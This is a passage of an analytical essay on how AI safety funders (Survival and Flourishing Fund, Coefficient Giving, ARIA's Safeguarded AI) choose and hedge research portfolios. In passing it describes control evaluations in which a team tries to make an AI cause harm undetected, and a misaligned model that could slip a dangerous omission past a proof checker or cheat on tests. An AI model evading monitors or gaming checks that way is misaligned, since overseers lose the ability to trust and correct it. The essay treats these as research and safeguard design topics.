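The growing use of AI could have a similar effect. According to a comment under *Lightcone Commons*, the fund's software in 2026 included an AI tool that suggested improvements to recommenders' notes, based on seven features that had made earlier notes useful. The tool seems harmless, since it deals with how recommenders explain their views. But if they all start using the same model to judge which projects are promising, its blind spots will affect every curve.

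Mowshowitz still prefers the S-process to the usual alternatives. He expects new donors will otherwise give a lot of money to cautious organisations that pass it on to others and make correlated mistakes. Lightcone Commons doesn't require evaluators to look at every application, and he plans to concentrate on the areas he knows. Evaluators who specialise will probably rely less on each other's signals. But fewer of them will then look at any one project, and it will be harder to notice that two projects in different areas depend on the same assumption.

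## Coefficient Giving: from open calls to commissioning missing projects

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, directs far more money than the Survival and Flourishing Fund and relies mainly on its own specialists to decide where it goes. It directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Most of that came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, which has no staff. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna says Coefficient Giving manages uncertainty largely by investing in expert grantmakers and trusting their judgement. Those grantmakers' expectations about future AI therefore strongly influence which safety research gets done.

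### The 2025 call for technical research

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited applications for technical AI safety research. The funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million, for anything from computing costs to a new research organisation. Applicants started with a 300-word expression of interest.

The call listed 21 research areas in five clusters. A star marked the eight areas that Open Philanthropy most wanted to fund. A dagger marked three for which it set a high bar, and it encouraged applicants who were considering several areas to avoid those. The last column below classifies each cluster by what the research needs in order to be useful:

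| Cluster | Areas | Starred | Daggered | What the research needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Language models that developers train to follow rules |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Language models, and in one area written reasoning |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Neural networks, and in one area written reasoning |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Neural networks |
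| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | No particular kind of AI |

All eight starred areas depend on the current paradigm. One is control evaluations, in which one team builds safeguards around an AI system and another tries to make the system cause harm without getting caught. The two areas most likely to survive a complete change of architecture, conceptual work on the risks of AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, both have daggers. Research on more transparent architectures also has a dagger, and even in that area applicants had to plan on eventually building a language model.

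Open Philanthropy (2025) explains the daggers in its guide to the areas. It thought transparent architectures and conceptual work each had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that new approaches to aligning superintelligence had not made clear progress. It also warned that its staff might not be able to tell useful proposals in these areas from off-target ones.

Low tractability is a good reason to rank a project lower, but the staff's lack of expertise is a limitation of the funder that money can fix. Suppose one proposal in five is useful and the staff can't tell which. A random grant is worth, on average, a fifth as much as a grant to a useful project. If there are plenty of useful proposals, the funder could spend up to four fifths of this part of its budget on reviewers who can identify them without doing worse.

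Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list favoured areas its evaluators knew, and that the assumptions behind the listed research might be wrong "or even confused". It also offered planning grants of three or six months for new approaches to superintelligence, a cheap way to find out whether an idea deserves more funding.

Within research on language models, the call took more account of other people's work than UK AISI's five criteria did. It wanted ways to find concepts inside models other than sparse autoencoders, the most widely studied method. Proposals to make models reason more in text had to go beyond what companies already had a commercial reason to do. In another area, applicants had to make the model itself more reliable and couldn't just add a monitor, because monitors have defects too. (Research on monitors could apply elsewhere in the call.)

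The call also hedged against uncertainty about how capable AI will become. Its two aims were to make agents of roughly human ability safe and to find methods that would still work far beyond that level, where Open Philanthropy expected many existing techniques to fail. This covers the capability condition in Dung and Mai's table, but it does not protect against a new architecture.

### Closing a call to look for gaps

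In a recruitment notice in May 2026, Coefficient Giving's staff described three sources of grants: proposals they receive, renewals for existing grantees, and their own project ideas. For the last kind, they identify a gap in the field, recruit a founder and help the new project start quickly. They had moved towards this approach as they came to expect advanced AI sooner, because many important gaps had attracted no good applications.

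They thought dozens of new projects were needed, including a credible scorecard of AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, technology for verifying agreements, and better monitoring of models' written reasoning.

This approach takes far more staff time per dollar than reviewing applications, so Coefficient Giving made room for it by closing its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which had a deadline of 25 January 2026. Its call for technical research had already ended on schedule in 2025. Coefficient Giving would have preferred to keep the governance call open alongside this approach, but it expected to direct around $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI grants in 2026 and had few staff to do this. A new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in the first year.

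Looking for gaps is an informal way of ranking projects by marginal contribution. In the worked example, a project's marginal contribution in a given world was its chance of success multiplied by the chance that everything already funded would fail. Grantmakers who ask what the field is missing are roughly estimating the second probability, which reviewers leave out when they score proposals one at a time and estimate only each one's chance of success.

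The answer also depends on how likely the grantmaker thinks each world is. In the four-project example, lowering the probability of readable reasoning from 0.60 to 0.45 made P4 (the architecture-independent theory) a better third project than P2 (the training for faithful reasoning). So two grantmakers who agree about every existing project could still disagree about which projects are missing.

All the examples in the recruitment notice could be useful within a few years, and none is specifically a hedge against a new architecture. That is reasonable for a funder who expects very capable AI soon, but one who expected it in 2045 would probably have chosen different examples.

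If Dasgupta and Maskin are right that researchers crowd into similar projects, a funder that waits for applications will receive too few unusual ones. A funder that recruits founders can create the missing projects, but it may leave other gaps that its own staff don't notice.

Open applications can reveal gaps that the staff hadn't considered. The training programme MATS, one of Coefficient Giving's best-known grantees, began as a side project of people linked to a Stanford student initiative, who thought future AI safety researchers needed a summer programme. It received its first $250,000 in 2019 and now trains around 100 people at a time. A funder could keep a small open call running for such ideas, even if its staff spend most of their time on commissioning.

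### Spreading money over worldviews

Coefficient Giving has long had a policy for hedging against its own mistakes. Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification*, defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. These beliefs can be about facts, morality, or how to reason under uncertainty. For example, he compares a campaign to free hens from cages with a charity that prevents malaria. The campaign does about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the charity if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a human's, but it does no good if hens don't matter morally.

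A funder who only cares about expected value might put everything into the most promising worldview. Karnofsky replies that this ignores diminishing returns. His rough guess was that, past a certain point, ten times as much money for a cause would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others, and count the good done by a tenth of the budget in an ordinary worldview as 1:

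| How the funder divides the budget | Good done |
|---|---|
| Everything to the best worldview | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| A tenth to each | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| 53% to the best, about 5% to each of the others | 15.7 |

The last row shows the best possible division if the ten-for-two rule holds at every scale. The argument works without risk aversion, but only if the worldviews are fairly close in expected value. If one were thousands of times better than the rest, diminishing returns wouldn't be enough to justify spreading the money.

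Karnofsky also argues from fairness. Suppose people with incompatible values had to agree on how to use their money before knowing who would be rich. They might agree that whoever ended up with most of it should support everyone's favourite causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018), he proposed dividing the money into "buckets" for worldviews that gave different weight to animals and to future people.

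Diversifying across causes does little to protect AI safety research against shared failure. If AI systems stop reasoning in readable text, malaria nets will still work and the organisation will still do some good, but its AI safety projects could all fail together. To hedge against that, it would have to fund AI safety projects that rely on different technical assumptions.

The argument from diminishing returns also applies to technical assumptions. Suppose there is an 85% chance that advanced AI will descend from today's systems and a 15% chance that it will have an entirely different architecture. Suppose also that each kind of research helps only in the scenario it is meant for, that both kinds are equally promising in their own scenarios, and that the ten-for-two rule holds for each. The funder should then spend about 8% of the money on research for a different architecture. This share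 depends on a rough guess about returns, and it would be lower if research for a new architecture is harder, as the daggers imply.

The argument from fairness doesn't apply to technical forecasts, because people who disagree about the architecture of future AI will eventually find out who was right, whereas disagreements about the moral importance of hens may go on forever. A funder has no duty to give each technical forecast a fair share of the money. It should support research based on an unlikely forecast only if that research might turn out to be useful.

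Another of Karnofsky's reasons, option value, applies particularly well here. Staff who know a field can expand its funding quickly if the organisation changes its mind. If nobody at Coefficient Giving can judge research on new architectures, it will be slow to respond when one appears. Hiring someone who can judge this research might be a better hedge than making several grants that nobody on staff can evaluate.

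### When one funder's assumptions become the field's

By Manifund's estimates, Coefficient Giving will supply a little over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2026. Its share may be falling, since the same estimates show Longview Philanthropy's funding growing from $60 million to $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation's from nothing to $250 million.

Coefficient Giving also directs money from donors other than Good Ventures, over $200 million in 2025 according to Stanford PACS. Tuna describes it as infrastructure that donors can use, which saves them from building their own foundations. But donors who all follow the same advice are no better protected against a mistaken assumption than a single donor giving the same total.

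A dominant funder also changes what researchers propose. Coefficient Giving told applicants to its governance call that knowing the broad perspective behind its AI grants would probably improve their chances, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. Its technical call openly steered people away from the areas it had marked with a dagger. Researchers who take that advice will build their skills and reputations in other areas, and some will later become reviewers. After a few years, the lack of good proposals in a neglected area may look like evidence that the area was never promising.

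A dispute about policy work shows how hard it can be to tell a shortage of projects from a shortage of money. Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. A staff member said that other donors had money for such work and that the shortage was of promising projects. A critic replied that Good Ventures' reluctance discouraged founders from starting projects, and that Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could do the work. Both could be right, because an earlier shortage of money can cause a shortage of projects.

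Concentrated funding has advantages too. A funder that knows most of the field can avoid paying for the same work twice, and it can afford to build a missing research community from scratch. Splitting the money between twenty like-minded funders would lose those advantages without adding any new assumptions. The field needs some money controlled by people with different expectations about the future. Coefficient Giving could arrange this itself by giving a few outside experts their own budgets. Smaller funders can also look for projects that Coefficient Giving's view of the future leaves out.

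### Why good organisations stay underfunded

A commenter on the recruitment notice, who has sometimes been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked why organisations Coefficient Giving likes still need funding if it has more money than it can spend. He named Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell, and thought each could make good use of another $10 million by Coefficient Giving's own standards. The fund's temporary recommenders move millions of dollars after a month or two of part-time work, so he argued that either giving money this way is easy enough for Coefficient Giving to do as well, or it is hard and the fund is doing harm.

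The author of the notice declined to discuss specific groups but gave four general reasons why a good organisation might have a funding gap:

- It wants to rely less on Coefficient Giving, and other money is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.
- It recently became able to use more money, and the staff can't reassess every grantee every few months.
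- It is waiting in the queue for a renewal or expansion.

He added that outsiders sometimes don't know about a large grant Coefficient Giving has just approved. He expected that many of the fund's grantees were also Coefficient Giving's, but he knew of reasons to doubt some of them and wondered whether grantmakers with more time would have made the same choice. New staff on his team would spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders, which take much more knowledge than responding to applications.

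The first two reasons explain why a gap can remain even if the funder is working well. The second is a judgement about marginal contribution, since an excellent organisation may already have funded its best work. But the last two support the commenter. A quick check may be enough if an organisation has already passed a full investigation and just needs more money.

When staff time is the tightest limit, a funder should compare options by the marginal benefit they add per hour of staff time. Suppose, for illustration, that starting a new organisation takes 200 hours and adds 10 units of safety benefit, while increasing an existing grant takes 10 hours and adds 2. The increase adds four times as much benefit per hour, so the funder should make increases like this first. Good opportunities for quick increases will run out, however, and they mostly strengthen work based on assumptions that the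 funder has already backed. The funder therefore still needs to look for gaps, but it shouldn't delay the increases until it has done so.

### How reliable are the estimates?

All of these comparisons need some estimate of what a grant is worth. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, tested how well people can make such estimates. Four years after the grants were made, he asked six researchers whose judgement he trusted to estimate how much difference each of nine grants had made relative to the others. The grants included technical research, fellowships and work on AI policy.

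The researchers used two methods. In the first, they compared pairs of grants in an app that turned their answers into a single scale. In the second, they compared each grant with a reference grant in the same category, and then compared the reference grants with a year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. After seeing both results, they made a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour and guessed again. Each person spent about two to three hours on this.

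Their first estimates were often inconsistent. Five researchers used both methods on nine grants, each time giving a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. In 19 of the 45 cases, a researcher's two ranges for the same grant didn't overlap. This happened on one grant for one researcher and on six for another.

Many of the researchers thought one grant accounted for most of the total value. Before the discussion, for example, one researcher assigned 71% of the total to a grant for research on AI politics at Oxford University, 3.3 times the next grant's share. After the discussion, the researchers used a scale on which the nine grants were supposed to add up to about 100, and their six ranges for the Oxford grant all overlapped. This is weak agreement, because one range ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and two others, −16 to 54 and 48 to 90, barely overlapped. Sempere considers the convergence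 a weak sign of accuracy, since it could come from shared knowledge or from social pressure, and suggests checking the results against a separate group.

The experiment was small, the estimates were rushed, and the discussion came a month later, so professional grantmakers might do better. Still, errors this large would make it hard to use marginal contributions precisely. In the worked example, P3 adds 0.1725 to P1 and P2 adds 0.135. If errors are independent and typically a factor of two in either direction, a funder would rank P3 above P2 only about 60% of the time. If one project were worth ten times as much as the other, the funder would rank them correctly 99% of the time.

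Large differences in value also make correlation less important. If one project is worth 3.3 times as much as the next, it stays ahead unless overlap with existing grants removes about 70% of its value. Shared assumptions therefore matter mainly when projects look similarly valuable or when the overlap is nearly complete.

Asking for more detailed inputs would quickly become time-consuming. Nine grants form 36 pairs, so spending five minutes on the overlap in each pair would take three hours, as long as the whole experiment took some participants. The final estimates left out overlap entirely, because dividing 100 points between grants treats their values as if they add up.

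For important decisions, Sempere recommends writing out the steps by which a grant would reduce risk. In his example of the Oxford group, he estimates a 12% chance that very general AI arrives before 2030, a 30% chance that it is built in Britain if so, and a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it in that case. He assumes that the group's work raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. He reports a reduction in existential risk of 0.081 percentage points, but his inputs multiply to 0.16. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges, his estimate rose to 0.52 points.

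These estimates are no more precise than the others, but their steps are visible, so a reader can find mistakes and see which assumptions the estimates share. If the estimates for several grants all include the 12% chance of very general AI before 2030, a funder who changes that figure will change all of them.

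## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: dropping a line of work when expectations changed

In 2025 the British research agency ARIA cancelled an £18 million award because it expected general progress in AI to produce much of what the award was meant to fund. The award was part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that sought mathematical guarantees that AI systems would operate safely. ARIA had designed the parts of the programme to work together, so the change in expectations also altered the value of all the other parts.

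### Three parts that needed each other

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) points out that testers can try only a finite number of prompts, so a clean result gives little confidence about what a model will do with other prompts. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, therefore wanted a limit on the probability of harm that would hold under every condition in a large, precisely described set. For example, a developer might have to prove that there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI system harming someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing.

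Such a proof needs a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, such as an electricity grid, and an exact statement of what counts as harm. Dalrymple planned to have advanced AI help write both and then search for the proof. A small, trusted program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it. He called this kind of safeguard a *gatekeeper*.

He divided the work into three technical areas, each of which had to answer a common objection:

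| Technical area | What it would produce | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| TA1: tools | A language and software for writing models and safety requirements and for checking proofs | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world |
| TA2: machine learning | AI that helps experts write models, finds proofs and trains controllers that pass the checks | Provably safe systems wouldn't be competitive |
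| TA3: applications | Products in use, for instance in energy or telecommunications | Nobody would adopt them |

Dalrymple thought success in any one area would be valuable, but showing a workable path to safe advanced AI would require success in all three. The areas were therefore largely complements. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for first-phase TA2 proposals, their schedules also depended on each other. The TA2 team had to approve the requirements for the TA1 software by May 2026 and would take over its maintenance in 2027. The TA3 teams would use tools from both other areas and provide the tests for judging TA2.

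### Stopping the £18 million award

ARIA split TA2 into two phases. In the first, it offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to spend three and a half months developing full proposals. In the second, one non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to do the research in 2026 and 2027.

The second phase ended before ARIA had chosen a team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he had come to think it more likely than not that no team would get the money. He expected that many of the capabilities TA2 was supposed to develop would arrive soon anyway, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

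ARIA announced the decision on 28 November 2025. Dalrymple says the decision came close to the 1 October application deadline, so he probably made it around September.

His evidence was that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. The last four or five had also exceeded expectations on METR's measure of the length of the tasks that models can complete. A run of surprises is better evidence than one surprising model. However, this measure mainly concerns software, and TA2 had four objectives:

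- Turning expert knowledge into mathematical models.
- Reasoning consistently from those models.
- Verifying that a plan or action is safe.
- Training controllers that perform well and can pass verification.

Writing a proof that a computer can check is similar to programming, so progress on software probably carries over to verification. That progress is weaker evidence that general-purpose models will soon be good at training a verifiable controller for an electricity grid.

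Later results have supported the forecast, at least for software. Nora Ammann, who took part in the original discussion and has since become programme director, published a second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which would have taken human engineers an estimated two to 17 weeks.

### Where the effort went

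ARIA moved the £18 million into TA1 and widened its aims, as Dalrymple had set out when he explained the cancellation. TA1's tools were originally for controlling physical systems, but they are now also supposed to help people verify software, hardware and scientific models. AI agents can write code much faster than people can check it, so Ammann wants the agents to produce proofs along with the code. Existing proof software was designed for human users, and ARIA is paying for a version that many agents can use in parallel.

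TA3 changed too. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency dropped a planned second call for applications in physical systems and turned its attention to cybersecurity. It has since committed £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. ARIA also renumbered the areas, so its current "TA2" means applications. (Here TA1, TA2 and TA3 keep their original meanings.)

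Cybersecurity had a good precedent in HACMS, an American defence programme led by Kathleen Fisher, who is now ARIA's chief executive. Its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Larger systems needed far more work to verify, but Ammann expects AI to change this. When the award was cancelled, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

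The change to TA3 also followed from a different belief, about whether countries and companies would cooperate. A revised version of the first thesis included a simplified model in which Dalrymple supposed that people expected provably safe AI to need 30 years of research and to provide only 3% of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. He hoped that a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%, which would make it rational for everyone to agree to use gatekeepers.

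By 2026 Ammann considered a timely international consensus less likely. ARIA also concluded that it had been wrong to hope companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. If companies will release powerful systems without a safer way to deploy them, demonstrating one is worth less and protecting infrastructure against those systems is worth more.

### How one belief changed the ranking

A project's payoff is the value it adds beyond what would have happened without it. TA2 could have met all its objectives and still added almost nothing if general-purpose models had reached the same abilities by the end of 2027. Those models were a substitute for TA2 but a complement to TA1, because better AI makes tools for AI-written proofs more useful.

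An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. A complete system is worth 100, but nothing if the tools, the machine learning or the applications are missing. TA1 and TA3 each have a 50% chance of success. If general progress doesn't supply the machine learning, a TA2 team has a 40% chance of building it. ARIA could instead spend the same money on TA1 and raise its chance to 60%. All the chances are independent.

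| Use of the money | 20% chance that general progress supplies the machine learning | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fund a TA2 team | 8 | 2 |
| Expand TA1 | 1 | 4 |

The TA2 team is the better choice if the chance that general progress will achieve what the team would is below two thirds. Above that, ARIA should expand TA1.

Cancelling one of several complementary projects is normally dangerous, because the others lose value. It worked here only because somebody else was likely to supply the missing part. If Dalrymple had decided that nobody could build the machine learning, he should still have cancelled TA2, but he should not have put the money into TA1.

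The example exaggerates how much the parts needed each other, since Dalrymple expected each to have some value alone. It also leaves out the possibility that AI companies might build TA1's tools as well, since models that can do TA2's work might make it easy to write good verification software. In the example, even with an 80% chance that general progress supplies the machine learning, expanding TA1 is no longer the better choice if the chance that someone else will build equivalent tools anyway is more than one in three.

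Dalrymple says AI companies are eager for hard new tasks to train their models on. This suggests that they would use ARIA's toolkit, but also that they might build something similar themselves. The best argument that they won't is that a company paying for a shared, open-source toolkit would get only part of the benefit, since everyone could use it. ARIA should apply to TA1 the same test that led it to drop TA2, particularly now that TA1 has the money.

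General progress, such as a more capable model from an AI company, also doesn't replace the institution ARIA wanted from TA2. The £18 million would have created or supported a non-profit with strong security and an independent board, partly because its work could have been dangerous if misused. The second-phase call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), allowed up to 40 pages on how the organisation would work and only 10 on the technical research. The case for funding it may still have weakened, because the organisation was meant to demonstrate an approach that ARIA no longer expects the world to adopt soon.

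### What the programme depends on now

TA2 would also have started from the leading companies' models, so ARIA always depended on those companies to some extent. But ARIA would have paid its own team to adapt the models to the programme's needs. Now it depends on the companies to make their models good at formal proof and to let other people use them for this work.

ARIA can make this more likely, much as research on readable reasoning can help keep reasoning readable. It plans to release the toolkit as open source, and AI companies could use it to train their models. A proof has to cover every case, so a model would find it harder to cheat than when its code only has to pass a set of tests. If the companies train their models with the toolkit, their next models should be better at using it.

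The programme also needs models that people can still direct. Ammann's open questions include whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030 and whether alignment methods will keep working if the paradigm changes. The proof checker catches false proofs, even those written by a misaligned model, but it can't catch a correct proof of the wrong requirement. A model that helps to write the safety requirements could leave out a danger, and everything it built would still pass. ARIA is therefore also funding ways for people to audit the requirements and the assumptions behind them.

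On the other hand, the tools don't require anyone to read a model's reasoning, because the checker examines only the finished proof. For a funder that has already backed several monitors of written reasoning, work like TA1 would be a useful hedge, though it protects only against harms that people can describe formally.

Work within TA1 seems to have become more concentrated. The Azimuth blog post *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) reports that many teams had been developing different formal languages, which one researcher was supposed to combine. Dalrymple then kept only a few teams on the main project and left the rest free to pursue their own ideas. The main project was left with a core piece of software, one general theory of how to build systems from smaller parts, and some example applications.

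The post's author was not involved and apologises for any errors. Theory projects cut off from the main project didn't necessarily lose their grants, and a later list from ARIA still shows 15 of the 22 as active. Concentrating on one theory may be the only way to finish usable software by the end of 2027, but it also makes more of the £18 million depend on that theory being practical.

It could make sense to revive something like TA2 if general-purpose models proved poor at modelling physical systems, if companies restricted access to their best models, or if models became too unreliable to use without the kind of secure organisation that TA2 would have created. The original TA3 would also be worth more if international agreement became more likely.

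ARIA could hardly reverse the decision within this programme. It had allocated all of TA1's money by May 2026, the programme ends in December 2027, and the TA2 research was supposed to take two years. ARIA has more freedom with applications, because it reviews new cybersecurity proposals in quarterly batches and may decide to fund none of them.

### Why ARIA could stop, and what it cost others

ARIA had committed only £1 million to TA2 when it changed its mind. It had told applicants from the beginning that it might fund nobody in the second phase. In the worked example, holding back most of the money was useful when the delay brought evidence about the world. Here, the evidence was about frontier models.

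The programme director also had unusual freedom in choosing projects. ARIA has selection criteria, but it lets directors choose a portfolio and bases the final selection on the programme as a whole, so a director can reject a strong proposal because the programme no longer needs it. UK AISI, by contrast, judged proposals for the Alignment Project against five published criteria.

ARIA asked TA2 applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already performed, then predict how those results would change over two years through their own work and through general AI progress. Other funders could ask the same question, because a good answer separates what the project adds from what would happen anyway. An applicant who can't give one may still have a good project, but the funder will find it hard to tell.

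The decision still depended partly on luck. Dalrymple says he hadn't realised he could abandon the selection so late until a colleague suggested it in conversation. A scheduled review before each phase would have been more reliable, especially if he had written down in advance how much general progress would make TA2 unnecessary. If he had reached this view before the second phase opened on 25 June 2025, applicants could have avoided months of work.

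That work was considerable, since a proposal had to be 30 to 50 pages long and include evidence that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if ARIA made the award. Ideally, applicants would also have written commitments from the people they planned to hire. Teams without a first-phase grant could apply too, but they had to prepare all this at their own expense, and ARIA's announcement doesn't mention any compensation. But they might have been worse off if ARIA had finished the selection, since they would have gone through reviews and interviews for an award that probably nobody would have received.

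The early TA3 teams also lost the chance to win larger second-phase grants for this kind of work. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. Knowledge of those supply chains is of little use in a bid to build secure software. ARIA let the existing projects run to their planned end and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

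Strong teams may be less willing to write long proposals for a funder that might cancel the award just before the deadline. A funder that wants to keep the option to cancel could promise to pay applicants for their time if it uses it. If ARIA funded all five places in the first phase, each team received about £200,000. Paying five more teams at that rate would have cost another £1 million, a small sum compared with the £18 million ARIA was able to redirect.
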